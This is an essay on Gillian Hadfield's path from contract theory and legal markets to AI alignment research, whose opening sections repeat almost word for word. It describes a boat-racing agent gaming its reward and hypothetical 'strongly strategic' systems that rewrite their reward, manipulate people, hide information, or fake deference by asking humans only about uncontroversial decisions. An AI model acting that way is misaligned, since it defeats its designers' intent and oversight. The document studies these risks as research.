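# Gillian Hadfield: from law and economics to AI alignment and governance

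## Contracts, legal markets and a theory of law, 1990–2017

Gillian Hadfield is a Canadian economist and legal scholar who holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. She is also a part-time visiting researcher at Google and chairs the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to her website. She turned to artificial intelligence after some 25 years of work on contracts, the market for lawyers and the question of what law is.

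AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on what the relevant people value. Developers often steer a system in training with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A developer who wants a video service to satisfy its viewers may score the system on minutes watched, because minutes are easy to count, and may end up with a system that keeps people watching things they later regret.

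Economists knew a version of this difficulty, which they call the principal-agent problem, long before there were AI systems to train. It is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims and not their own. The obvious remedy is a contract that ties pay to results, but nobody can write one that covers everything. The parties fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to spell out, and leave out still others because no judge could check what happened. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not say what should happen in every situation that may arise. Hadfield later brought the comparison between incomplete contracts and faulty reward functions to AI research.

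### An economist in a law school

Hadfield read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* as an undergraduate at Queen's University in Ontario and wanted to work on equally large questions with more formal tools (Patel 2025, *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*). She went to Stanford for a law degree (1988) and a doctorate in economics (1990). Between the two degrees she clerked for a year for Patricia Wald, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington. Her curriculum vitae lists her thesis as *Commitment and the Design of Long-Term Contracts*. Its committee included Paul Milgrom and Kenneth Arrow, both leading economic theorists.

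She then had to choose between an economics department and a law school. Economics was at the start of a wave of formal theory, and she told Patel that she liked the mathematics but thought the field was missing the issues that interested her. She expected more freedom at a law school. She joined Berkeley's law school in 1990, moved to the University of Toronto in 1995, and taught from 2001 to 2018 at the University of Southern California, where she became professor of both law and economics.

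### Franchises and the gaps in contracts

Hadfield's first major article, "Problematic Relations: Franchising and the Law of Incomplete Contracts", appeared in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1990. Franchising is a good case for the theory because franchise contracts have such large gaps. The owner of a brand licenses a local operator to run an outlet, often for many years. The operator pays at the start for premises, equipment and training, much of it worthless outside the brand. The brand owner needs to be able to change products, suppliers and standards as the market changes, so the contract gives it wide discretion. Once the operator has invested, the owner can use that discretion against the operator, for example by licensing a second outlet nearby.

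If the contract doesn't mention second outlets, a court has to decide how to treat the omission. The judge can hold that whatever the text does not forbid is allowed, or can ask what each side must have relied on for the deal to make sense, and fill the gap from trade custom or a general duty of good faith. The second approach is hard for judges, who know less about the business than either party does. Hadfield took up that difficulty in a 1994 article on judicial competence in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. She recalled to Patel that economists first responded to a failed contract by saying its drafters should have designed it better, and only later accepted that no design is perfect. On that view, much of what makes a contract work lies outside its text, in courts and custom.

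### The price of lawyers

Much of the money spent on using those courts goes to lawyers. In *The Price of Law*, Hadfield (2000) asked why lawyers are so expensive. The usual explanations are the vices of the profession, the cost of legal training, and the monopoly that the state grants to lawyers, who control entry to their own profession in the name of protecting the public. She found some truth in each explanation but none of them compelling. If training is expensive because law is complicated, for instance, the complexity of law still needs to be explained.

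*The Price of Law* (Hadfield, 2000) attributes the price of lawyers to the nature of legal reasoning and to increasing returns to specialisation and cognitive skill. A lawyer who has mastered a difficult field can handle the next case in it with far less effort than a newcomer, so work and fees become concentrated among a few lawyers. Corporations can outbid individuals for these lawyers' time, so the price of law also determines whom the legal system serves.

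That account puts less weight on the lawyers' monopoly than her later work does. The subtitle of her "Legal Barriers to Innovation", published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2008, described professional control as a growing economic cost to corporate clients. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gillian Hadfield on Right-Regulating Legal Markets* covers the institutional part of the argument. In most American industries, regulators consult economists and market participants before making rules. In law, the bar associations and the courts make the rules, and they are badly placed to see how those rules affect prices and innovation. They forbid anyone without a licence to practise law, and they restrict outside investment in law firms and partnerships between lawyers and other professions. A firm that cannot sell shares must pay for new software out of this year's fees, which is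 a poor way to finance anything that takes five years to pay off. Hadfield called the legal system "economic infrastructure" and thought training in legal argument was poor preparation for designing it.

The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. If entry rules are the problem, a state can change them, but new competitors would only partly solve a problem caused by the complexity of law itself.

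Households were in a worse position than companies. Hadfield wrote in the journal *Daedalus* in 2014 that the vast majority of ordinary Americans have no real access to the legal system for the claims they bring or face. She thought state courts had the power to change this if they were willing to use it, and Utah's supreme court was. Hadfield served on the Utah task force on regulatory reform in 2018–2019 and on the task force that carried out its plans in 2019–2020, both under the court and the state bar association. In August 2020 the court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which firms with non-lawyer owners, or with software and non-lawyer staff doing legal work, could apply to serve the public. The sandbox was probably the most direct test her views on entry would get. It could not test her argument of 2000, because Utah changed who may sell legal help but left the law as complicated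 as before.

In *More Markets, More Justice*, Hadfield (2019) went further and proposed competition in the rules themselves, with people and organisations choosing among private suppliers of rules and dispute resolution who would compete on cost and quality. She could propose this because she no longer thought that only a state can make law. In *Legal Markets*, Hadfield (2019) observed that economists take an effective legal system for granted. By then she had spent years studying what such a system consists of.

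### What is law?

Hadfield did that work with Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford. They reviewed the literature on the rule of law and found that it rested on one of two assumptions. Some theorists assume a government that can force people to obey by punishing them, while others assume that people naturally prefer fairness, or prefer to comply with whatever is called law. The first assumption doesn't explain how law begins where no such government exists, and the second doesn't explain where the preference comes from. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) built a model that makes neither assumption.

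They say a group has legal order when an identifiable body deliberately decides which acts are wrongful and, as a result, people mostly avoid those acts. Custom that develops on its own does not qualify, because nobody can change it deliberately. The definition does not require police or prisons. In their view, medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California had law without any central force to impose it.

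The model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who trade over and over. Buyers pay in advance. Now and then the seller gets a chance to save money at one buyer's expense, and the only penalty available is a boycott: a buyer can skip the next purchase. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in a draft of *What is Law?*, assume that one boycotter is too few to deter the seller and that two are enough. Write P for the price, c for the cost the seller avoids by cheating, and δ for what a dollar next period is worth to the seller today. The assumption is then:

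δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ)

If the price is 100, honest delivery costs 55, and δ is 0.9, an honest sale earns the seller 45, while cheating A saves 55. If only A stays away next time, the seller loses one sale, worth 40.5 today, so cheating is profitable. If B stays away too, the loss is 81, which exceeds the saving. A therefore needs B's help to deter cheating, though B has lost nothing and in this model does not care what happens to A.

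Earlier theories of merchant boycotts, including one Weingast wrote with Milgrom and Douglass North in 1990, assumed that everybody recognises cheating when it happens. Hadfield and Weingast dropped this assumption. In their model, each buyer judges deliveries by private standards that outsiders cannot work out. For example, a manufacturer that keeps no stock will treat a two-day delay as a serious breach, while one with a full warehouse may not notice it. One buyer therefore cannot tell whether another's complaint is fair, and the seller cannot avoid offences it cannot predict. If each buyer simply announced its own grievances, the boycott would not deter the seller from cheating.

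The buyers need a classification institution, meaning any body or practice that determines which acts are acceptable in a group. The authors' examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the US Supreme Court. In the model, this institution declares deliveries wrongful or not wrongful but punishes nobody. Its reasoning lets all three parties predict the next ruling, so the buyers know when to boycott and the seller knows what to avoid.

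B also needs a reason to join the boycott. Suppose the good is worth 150 to B and the seller has a chance to cheat B one time in five. Buying is then worth 20 to B on average even if the seller takes every chance, so a boycott costs B 20 and cannot undo A's loss. But suppose the institution would also condemn half of the acts that B regards as wrongs, and that deterring those acts is worth 15 to B in every later period. The deterrence lasts only if B boycotts, because the others can't see B's opinion of the institution and must infer it from B's conduct. If B goes on buying, A and the seller conclude that B no longer finds the rulings worth defending. A then stops boycotting, and the seller cheats both of them from then on. B therefore has a reason to give up 20 once in order to keep 15 in each later period.

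Hadfield and Weingast derived from this several features of law that legal philosophers usually justify on moral grounds. Rules have to be general and fairly stable, because buyers support the institution only if past rulings are a guide to future ones. They have to cover B's troubles as well as A's, or B will not take part. A single authority must make the final ruling, because conflicting rulings would leave buyers unsure when to act. That authority should be neutral, because a biased judge is harder to predict. The proceedings should be open, so that people with unusual circumstances can have them considered when the institution decides what is wrongful.

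The International Center for Law & Economics describes the result as an existence proof that legal order of this kind can, in principle, arise without central enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast did not model how a group comes to adopt an institution. The incentive to boycott also depends on each buyer being indispensable. With a thousand buyers, one who quietly kept buying would reveal little and do little harm, and it is not obvious that the argument still holds at that scale. The model also does not guarantee equal treatment. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller between them, the rules need not protect a third buyer who is a peasant. In the model, rules protect the people whose help is needed to enforce them. This seems to me a less comforting theory of law than the list of virtues suggests, and perhaps a more realistic one.

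## Contracts, legal markets and a theory of law, 1990–2017

Gillian Hadfield is a Canadian economist and legal scholar who holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. She also works part-time as a visiting researcher at Google and chairs the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to her website. She turned to artificial intelligence after some 25 years of work on contracts, the market for lawyers and the question of what law is.

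AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on what the relevant people actually value. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour and so shapes what it learns to pursue. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Someone who wants a video service to satisfy its viewers may score the system on viewing time, because minutes are easy to count, and may end up with a system that keeps people watching things they later regret.

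Economists knew a version of this difficulty long before there were AI systems to train. The principal-agent problem, as they call it, is how to get someone who acts for you to serve your aims and not their own. The obvious remedy is a contract that ties pay to results, but nobody can write one that says what should happen in every situation. The parties fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to spell out, and leave out others because no judge could check what happened. Contracts with such gaps are called incomplete, and nearly all real contracts are. Hadfield later brought to AI research the comparison between an incomplete contract and a faulty reward function.

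### An economist in a law school

Hadfield told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that she read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* as an undergraduate at Queen's University in Ontario and wanted to work on questions of that size with more formal tools. She earned a law degree (1988) and a doctorate in economics (1990) at Stanford. Between the two degrees, she clerked for a year for Patricia Wald, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington. According to her curriculum vitae, her thesis was titled *Commitment and the Design of Long-Term Contracts*, and the economic theorists Paul Milgrom and Kenneth Arrow were on the committee.

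She then had to choose between an economics department and a law school. Economics was at the start of a wave of formal theory, and she told Patel that she liked the mathematics but thought the field was missing the issues that interested her. She expected more freedom at a law school and joined Berkeley's in 1990. She moved to the University of Toronto in 1995, and from 2001 to 2018 she taught at the University of Southern California, where she became professor of both law and economics.

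### Franchises and the gaps in contracts

Her article "Problematic Relations: Franchising and the Law of Incomplete Contracts" appeared in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1990. Franchising is a good case for the theory of incomplete contracts because franchise contracts leave such large gaps. The owner of a brand licenses a local operator to run an outlet, often for many years. The operator pays at the start for premises, equipment and training, much of it worthless outside the brand. The brand owner needs room to change products, suppliers and standards as the market changes, so the contract gives it wide discretion. Once the operator has invested, the owner can use that discretion against the operator, for example by licensing a second outlet nearby.

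If the contract does not mention second outlets, a court has to decide what the omission means. A judge can hold that the owner may do whatever the text does not forbid, or can ask what each side must have relied on for the deal to make sense and fill the gap from trade custom or a general duty of good faith. The second approach is difficult for judges, who know less about the business than either party does. Hadfield examined judicial competence in a 1994 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. She recalled to Patel that economists' first response to a failed contract was that its drafters should have designed it better; the harder idea to accept was that no design is ever perfect. On that view, much of what makes a contract work lies outside its text, in courts and custom.

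### The price of lawyers

Using those courts costs money, much of which goes to lawyers. Hadfield (2000), in *The Price of Law*, examined the usual explanations for why lawyers are so expensive: the vices of the profession, the cost of legal training, and the monopoly that the state grants to lawyers, who control entry to their own profession in the name of protecting the public. She found some truth in each explanation but none of them compelling. For instance, if training is expensive because law is complicated, we still need to explain why law is so complicated.

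Hadfield attributed the price of law to the nature of legal reasoning and to increasing returns to specialisation and cognitive skill. A lawyer who has mastered a difficult field can handle another case in it with far less effort than a newcomer, so the work and fees are concentrated among a few lawyers. Corporations can outbid individuals for these lawyers' time, so the price of law also determines whom the legal system serves.

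That account puts less weight on the lawyers' monopoly than her later work does. The subtitle of her 2008 *Stanford Law Review* article, "Legal Barriers to Innovation", describes professional control as a growing economic cost in corporate legal markets. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gillian Hadfield on Right-Regulating Legal Markets* covers the institutional half of the case. Regulators in most of the economy draw on experts and market participants before they make a rule, but in law the bar associations and courts make the rules, and they are badly placed to see how those rules affect prices and innovation. They forbid unlicensed people to practise law, and they restrict both outside investment in law firms and partnerships between lawyers and other professions. A firm that cannot sell shares must pay for new software largely out of the current year's fees, which is a poor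 way to finance anything that takes five years to pay off. On this argument, the legal system is "economic infrastructure", and training in legal reasoning is poor preparation for designing it.

The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A state can change its entry rules to let in new competitors, but that will have limited effect if the trouble is the complexity of law itself.

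Households were in a worse position than companies. Hadfield wrote in the journal *Daedalus* in 2014 that the vast majority of ordinary Americans have no real access to the legal system for the claims they bring or face. She thought state courts could change this if they had the will, and Utah's did. In 2018 the state's supreme court and bar association set up a task force on regulatory reform. Hadfield served on it and then, until 2020, on the task force that worked on carrying out the reform. In August 2020 the court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which firms with non-lawyer owners, or with software and non-lawyer staff doing legal work, could apply to serve the public. Hadfield was unlikely to get a more direct test of her views on entry to the legal market. The trial could not test her argument of 2000, because Utah changed who may sell legal help but left the law as complicated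 as before.

Hadfield (2019), in *More Markets, More Justice*, went further and proposed competition in the rules themselves. People and organisations would choose among suppliers of rules and dispute resolution, who would compete on cost and quality. The proposal makes sense only if bodies other than states can make law. In *Legal Markets*, a survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Hadfield (2019), who had by then spent years studying what an effective legal system consists of, observed that economists take such a system for granted.

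### What is law?

Hadfield did that work with Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford. They found that the literature on the rule of law rested on one of two assumptions. Some theorists assume a government that can make people obey by punishing them, while others assume that people naturally prefer fairness, or prefer to comply with whatever is called law. The first assumption does not help explain how law begins where no such government exists, and the second does not explain why people have the preference. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) built a model that makes neither assumption.

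Hadfield and Barry Weingast say a group has legal order when an identifiable body deliberately decides which acts are wrongful and people, as a result, mostly avoid those acts. Custom that develops on its own does not qualify, because nobody chose it. The definition does not require police or prisons. They say medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California appear to have had legal order without any central force to impose it.

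The model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who trade over and over. Buyers pay in advance. Now and then the seller gets a chance to save money at one buyer's expense, and the only penalty available is a boycott: a buyer can skip the next purchase. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in a draft of *What is Law?*, assume that one boycotter is too few to deter the seller and that two are enough. Write P for the price, c for the cost the seller avoids by cheating, and δ for what a dollar next period is worth to the seller today. The assumption is then:

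δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ)

Suppose the price is 100, honest delivery costs the seller 55, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. An honest sale earns the seller 45, while cheating A saves 55. If only A stays away next time, the seller loses one sale, worth 40.5 today, so cheating is profitable. If B stays away too, the loss is 81 and cheating is unprofitable. A therefore needs B's help to deter the seller, though B has lost nothing and in this model does not care what happens to A.

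Earlier theories of merchant boycotts, including one that Weingast had published in 1990 with Douglass North and Hadfield's teacher Milgrom, assumed that everybody recognises cheating when it happens. Hadfield and Weingast dropped this assumption and had each buyer judge deliveries by private standards that outsiders cannot work out. For example, a manufacturer that keeps no stock will treat a two-day delay as a serious breach, while one with a full warehouse may not notice. One buyer cannot tell what another will count as cheating, and the seller cannot avoid offences it cannot predict. If each buyer only announced its own grievances, the boycott would not deter cheating.

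The buyers need a classification institution, meaning any body or practice that determines for a group which acts are acceptable. The paper's examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the US Supreme Court. In the model, this institution declares deliveries wrongful or not wrongful but does not punish anyone. Its reasoning lets all three parties predict the next ruling, so the buyers know when to boycott and the seller knows what to avoid.

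B also needs a reason to join the boycott. Suppose the good is worth 150 to B and the seller has a chance to cheat B one time in five. Buying is then worth 20 to B on average even if the seller takes every chance, so boycotting means giving up 20 once, and it can't undo A's loss. But suppose the institution would also condemn half of the acts that B regards as wrongs, and that deterring those acts is worth 15 to B in every later period. The deterrence lasts only if B boycotts, because the others cannot see B's private opinion of the institution and have to infer it from what B does. If B keeps buying, A and the seller conclude that B no longer finds the rulings worth defending. A then stops boycotting and the seller cheats both of them from then on, so B loses the 15 a period.

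Hadfield and Weingast derived from this several features of law that legal philosophers usually justify on other grounds, such as fairness. Rules must be general and fairly stable, because a buyer supports the institution only if past rulings help predict future ones. They must cover B's troubles as well as A's, or B will not take part. Conflicting rulings would leave the buyers unsure when to act, so a single authority must make the final ruling. That authority should be neutral, because a biased judge is harder to predict. Proceedings should be open so that people in unusual circumstances can argue their case before the institution decides what is wrongful.

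The International Center for Law & Economics describes the result as an existence proof that legal order of this kind can, in principle, arise without central enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast did not model how a group comes to adopt an institution. The incentive to boycott also depends on each buyer being indispensable to the boycott. With a thousand buyers, one who kept buying would do little harm, and it is not obvious that the argument holds for a group that large. The model also does not guarantee equal treatment. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller between them, the rules need not protect a third buyer who is a peasant.

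In an early response to Hadfield and Weingast's work, a writer at the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) agreed that the concept of the rule of law was a mess, and that this mattered because powerful bodies were spending money on development policies they did not understand. But the writer was skeptical that the solution lay in microfoundations, which means deriving institutions from the choices of individuals. Hadfield and Weingast continued with that approach. According to Econlib, they argued in a later paper that the rule of law is stable only where private individuals do a substantial part of the enforcement, so even a government with police cannot sustain law alone.

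### Rules for a Flat World

Hadfield's book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) applied this theory to the modern economy. It is about legal infrastructure, the institutions and practices that produce, apply and update rules, as distinct from the rules themselves. She treats law as a technology in the economist's sense, a way of turning inputs into outputs. The output is a normative social order, in which a group shares standards of acceptable conduct and enforces them.

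Hadfield explained to Patel that a group with a stable order produces more, and that a richer group can support more specialised trades, which bring conduct that the old rules do not classify. Her example is a bow maker who stops making bows to supervise apprentices. The group has always disapproved of people who sit under a tree while others work, so it must decide whether the bow maker is idling or doing something it should welcome. Elders can settle a few such questions, but as the questions multiplied, societies added chieftains, councils, courts and legislatures.

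Hadfield argued that this process no longer adapted law fast enough to keep up with technology and the economy. She wanted to challenge the assumption that law must take its present form, as text written by governments. The book also introduced regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete to oversee firms under a government's supervision.

Societies may well have added institutions as they grew, but it does not follow that private suppliers should provide the next ones. Hadfield's model with Weingast shows that order can exist without a state among buyers who need each other. A worldwide market in rules would also affect many people whose cooperation no supplier needs, which would put them in the position of the peasant. Hadfield was aware of some such danger, and wrote in *More Markets, More Justice* that legal rules require special protection.

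She received the Mundell Medal for Excellence in Legal Writing two years after the book came out. The University of Toronto's *Prof. Gillian Hadfield* lists the medal without linking it to a particular work. Oxford University Press published a paperback in 2020 with a new prologue on AI.

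## The turn to AI alignment, 2016–2023

Hadfield came to AI through her son Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist then at Berkeley. She told Patel that around 2016 and 2017 she began talking about AI safety with her son, and then with others in the field. The field was small, and its members worried mostly about a single superintelligent system taking over the world. She had no idea whether anyone could build one, but she found the problems challenging and thought she had something to contribute.

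The field first held Hadfield's interest because she sensed that "these folks are all reinventing everything". AI researchers were asking how to align a system with one person or with many, and how to add up what those people wanted. Economists had long worked on adding up people's welfare. Hadfield could not program, but during her doctorate she had learned game theory and how to model agents that pursue goals, and AI researchers use much the same tools.

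One of their standard examples was an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing video game and rewarded for the points it earned. The agent learned to score highly by circling a cluster of targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield saw the reward as a badly designed contract. When Patel suggested that the developers had just chosen the wrong reward, Hadfield agreed that they could fix this one by rewarding a win. "But you can't do that with everything," she said, and economists had learned the same about contracts.

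### Why rewards have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from economists' ideal of a complete contingent contract. This is an enforceable contract that specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible state of the world. Under such a contract, the agent does what the principal wants because no other action pays better. A reward function also assigns a value to every combination of state and action, but those values may be right only in the situations the designer thought about.

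Most of the reasons why real contracts fall short of this ideal have a counterpart in AI:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every event | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly |
| No court could verify what happened | No known technique can teach the system the goal |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
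| The parties leave the gap for a judge to fill | The designer leaves the gap for a third party to fill |
| One party hides what it knows about a gap | The designer withholds data to improve training, or an advanced system withholds information to protect its current reward |

Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately, because they expect to learn more and may do better to wait than to write detailed terms in ignorance. Hadfield's 1994 article on judges had dealt with such contracts. An AI developer similarly chooses between releasing a system with a rough reward and holding it back until there is enough information to write a better one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that the parallel is weakest for strategic behaviour, because nobody bargains with a machine over its reward.

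Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They wanted AI researchers to approach rewards the way contract theorists approached contracts. Those theorists had stopped looking for the complete contract and instead studied which incomplete one works best.

### Measurable and unmeasurable tasks

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Hadfield's teacher Milgrom showed that a gap in one part of a contract can be a reason to weaken another part. Their example is a teacher who can drill pupils for a standardised test or teach them to solve problems creatively. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, which are all it can measure, the teacher has a reason to spend more time on drilling and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a flat salary, even though the scores are easy to collect.

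Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a self-driving car poses the same problem. A developer can easily score speed and collisions but will struggle to score how well the car accommodates other drivers. If the reward for speed is strong and precise while the reward for courtesy is weak and unreliable, training will favour speed at the expense of courtesy. The developer may therefore have to weaken the reward for speed deliberately. Engineers who improve one component at a time will miss this, because improving one can make another worse.

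Another remedy from contract theory is to sell the firm to the agent, who then keeps the profit and has a reason to care about everything that affects it. The designers of a social network's photo-tagging software, for example, could reward it for the growth of the network and its advertising revenue as well as for correct tags, and penalise it for bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, a score for tagging accuracy would have counted only a few more wrong labels, but the company's wider results would probably have shown how much worse this error was. The remedy works only as far as a company's results reflect what people value, and harm to people who are neither customers nor advertisers may never affect those results.

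### An agent without aims of its own

The analogy has an obvious limit. A principal has to pay a human agent because the agent has aims of their own, whereas an AI system supposedly has only the aims its designer gave it, which would leave no conflict for a contract to settle.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that the system gets its aims from the reward its designer wrote, which may differ from the one the designer intended. When a system is trained on a reward that differs from what people value, it and its designer pursue different goals, and each can gain at the other's expense. The two call such a system weakly strategic, and the boat-racing agent fits the description. A strongly strategic system would go further and rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018 they did not know whether strongly strategic systems would ever exist.

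Their suggestions for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. One draws on Michael Spence's theory of job-market signals, in which employers can use education to identify able applicants if it is easier for them to get than for others. Being overruled by a human lowers a badly aligned AI system's own score more than a well-aligned one's, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might indicate how well aligned it is. They also recognized that a system could defeat this test by asking often, but only about decisions on which it and the human already agree. Another suggestion is that changing a strongly strategic system's reward might be like renegotiating a contract, where the old terms determine how much the other side can demand, so designers should write the first reward with later changes in mind.

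The answer seems good enough for the lesson about measurement, which requires only a gap between what the designer scores and what the designer wants. The suggestions about signals and renegotiation also require a system that anticipates what people will do, and the boat-racing agent did not do this.

### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI researchers had more to learn from contract law than from the economics of contracts. They borrowed an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it is put to work, a vase of water stands in its path, and its reward function does not cover vases.

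The numbers in this example are illustrative, as the original has none. The robot gets 1 point for each box it moves. In the time available, it can move 10 boxes if it goes round the vase, or 12 if it goes straight through and breaks the vase, which is worth 20. Going straight through scores higher on the stated reward, 12 points to 10, but its value to people is 12 − 20 = −8, compared with 10 for going round.

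A human mover with the same contract would walk round the vase. The contract does not mention vases either, but she expects that if she broke one she would have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Lawyers say that the contract contains an implied term. If she subtracts 20 points for the vase, the shortcut scores −8 and walking round scores 10. She does not need to know the exact penalty, because the shortcut gains only 2 points and any penalty above 2 is enough to send her round. If she is unsure whether anyone would object, a chance of more than one in ten of a 20-point penalty is enough.

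The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a fixed penalty would fail in other situations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients. If each box is worth 15, going through is worth 180 − 20 = 160 and going round 150, so the mover should break the vase. Then they suppose that the vase is sacred, and that the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A penalty above 30, instead of 20, would make going round the better choice again.

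They conjectured that "any robust solution to the AI alignment problem" would need norms from outside the reward function. The machine would have to predict what a community would treat as wrongful in the circumstances, an ability Hadfield later called normative competence. They thought loading the community's values into the machine was as impossible as writing a complete contract. The machine would also need a reason to act on its predictions. Fines and lost jobs are hard to apply to software, so they looked to guilt and shame, through which people penalise themselves. A designer could imitate these by subtracting points whenever the system predicts that people would condemn an action.

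This does not fully close the gap, because the deduction is itself part of a reward function that somebody has to design, and the system's predictions can be wrong. The paper contains no proof that outside norms are necessary. When Patel asked Hadfield whether there was one, she answered that people would not want to admit anyone "to our club who doesn't know how to follow our rules". That explains why people would want systems that know how to follow their rules, but it does not show that every other approach must fail.

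### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) called for social science alongside the engineering in *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, their slides for a talk that May. For machines to interpret human norms, people have to understand how norms work, including those that seem to have no purpose.

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if breaking it does no direct harm to anyone, however much it means to the people who follow it. The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, have many such rules about arrows. The men smoke the feathers, keep the arrows warm and carry far more of them than they need. On nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and 9 used. The village mocks the one man who makes his arrows differently. A robot that learned only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the village's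 rules. Hadfield and her coauthors asked what a group gains from having such rules.

The simulated groups have 100 members each and follow the Hadfield-Weingast model, in which order depends on bystanders who help to punish rule-breakers. Some members always punish violations and others never do. The program pairs members at random, making one the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks it. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change, but the victim still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave permanently at any time, and staying benefits them only if more than half of the others are punishers.

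A member who has seen α punishers and β non-punishers expects the next bystander to punish with probability α / (α + β). In a settled group, members start as if they had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, which gives 60%, and seeing one more bystander fail to punish lowers that only to 59%. To simulate a crisis of confidence, the researchers reduced the starting values to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but one non-punisher now lowers it to 40%, and members may leave a group that is worth staying in. Silly rules give members more chances to see who punishes between the occasions that matter.

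The researchers simulated 1,000 groups for each setting. After a crisis of confidence, about 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of interactions still existed after 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

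Punishers give up points in every interaction to show that they are punishers, and these benefits of silly rules depend on that loss being small. In settled groups, where members had little left to learn, a loss of 0.02 points was enough to make the groups with the most silly rules collapse quickly.

The simulated members follow a formula and are not trained AI systems, so the results are not direct evidence of how current models behave. They do suggest a risk in deploying machines that ignore silly rules. If many self-driving cars ignored the minor customs of the road, human drivers might lose some of their evidence about whether others still enforce the important rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

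### A taboo on a harmless berry

The next study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), used agents that learn. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, ate berries worth 4 points each in a small two-dimensional world. One colour of berry was poisonous, and the poison took effect 100 steps later, cutting the value of further berries to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it.

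Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the attacker and 35 from the target. In some populations the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and an agent that hit the offender gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In other populations the researchers made a harmless berry taboo as well.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, because the punishment came much sooner after the berry than the poison's effects did. Groups with an extra taboo on the harmless berry earned more for a while in the middle of training, even though each punishment reduced the group's total score by 20 points. The researchers compared 15 populations of each kind over ten stages of training. The extra taboo gave a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, though the sixth-stage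 result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice. An agent has to learn separately to avoid each forbidden berry, but chasing and hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offender ate. With two taboos there are more offences early on, so agents learn to punish effectively sooner, and the punishment teaches everyone to avoid the poisonous berry. When agents were tested singly in an otherwise empty room, those from groups with two taboos were quicker to punish an offender and better at avoiding the poisonous berry, which fits this explanation.

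The researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for enforcing them, so the study does not show how either could arise. They also warn that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues presented the work as a way to study cultural evolution. For AI, it shows that an agent can learn a rule from other agents' punishments when those punishments make it lose points. The robot with the vase cannot learn this way, because its reward does not depend on anyone's disapproval. Current language models differ from both, since they learn about many human norms from text before they interact with any community.

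### Facts and violations

A machine that fills gaps in its instructions has to judge whether an act breaks a rule. A developer might train it only on facts. To enforce a ban on obscene comments, for instance, the developer could ask people which comments are obscene and have the software flag similar ones. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether this approach gives the same answers as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

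The researchers wrote four simple codes, for clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 pictures or snippets of text for each code. For each item, twenty people who had not seen the code said which of the features were present, and the researchers recorded a violation if a person found any of them. Another twenty people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

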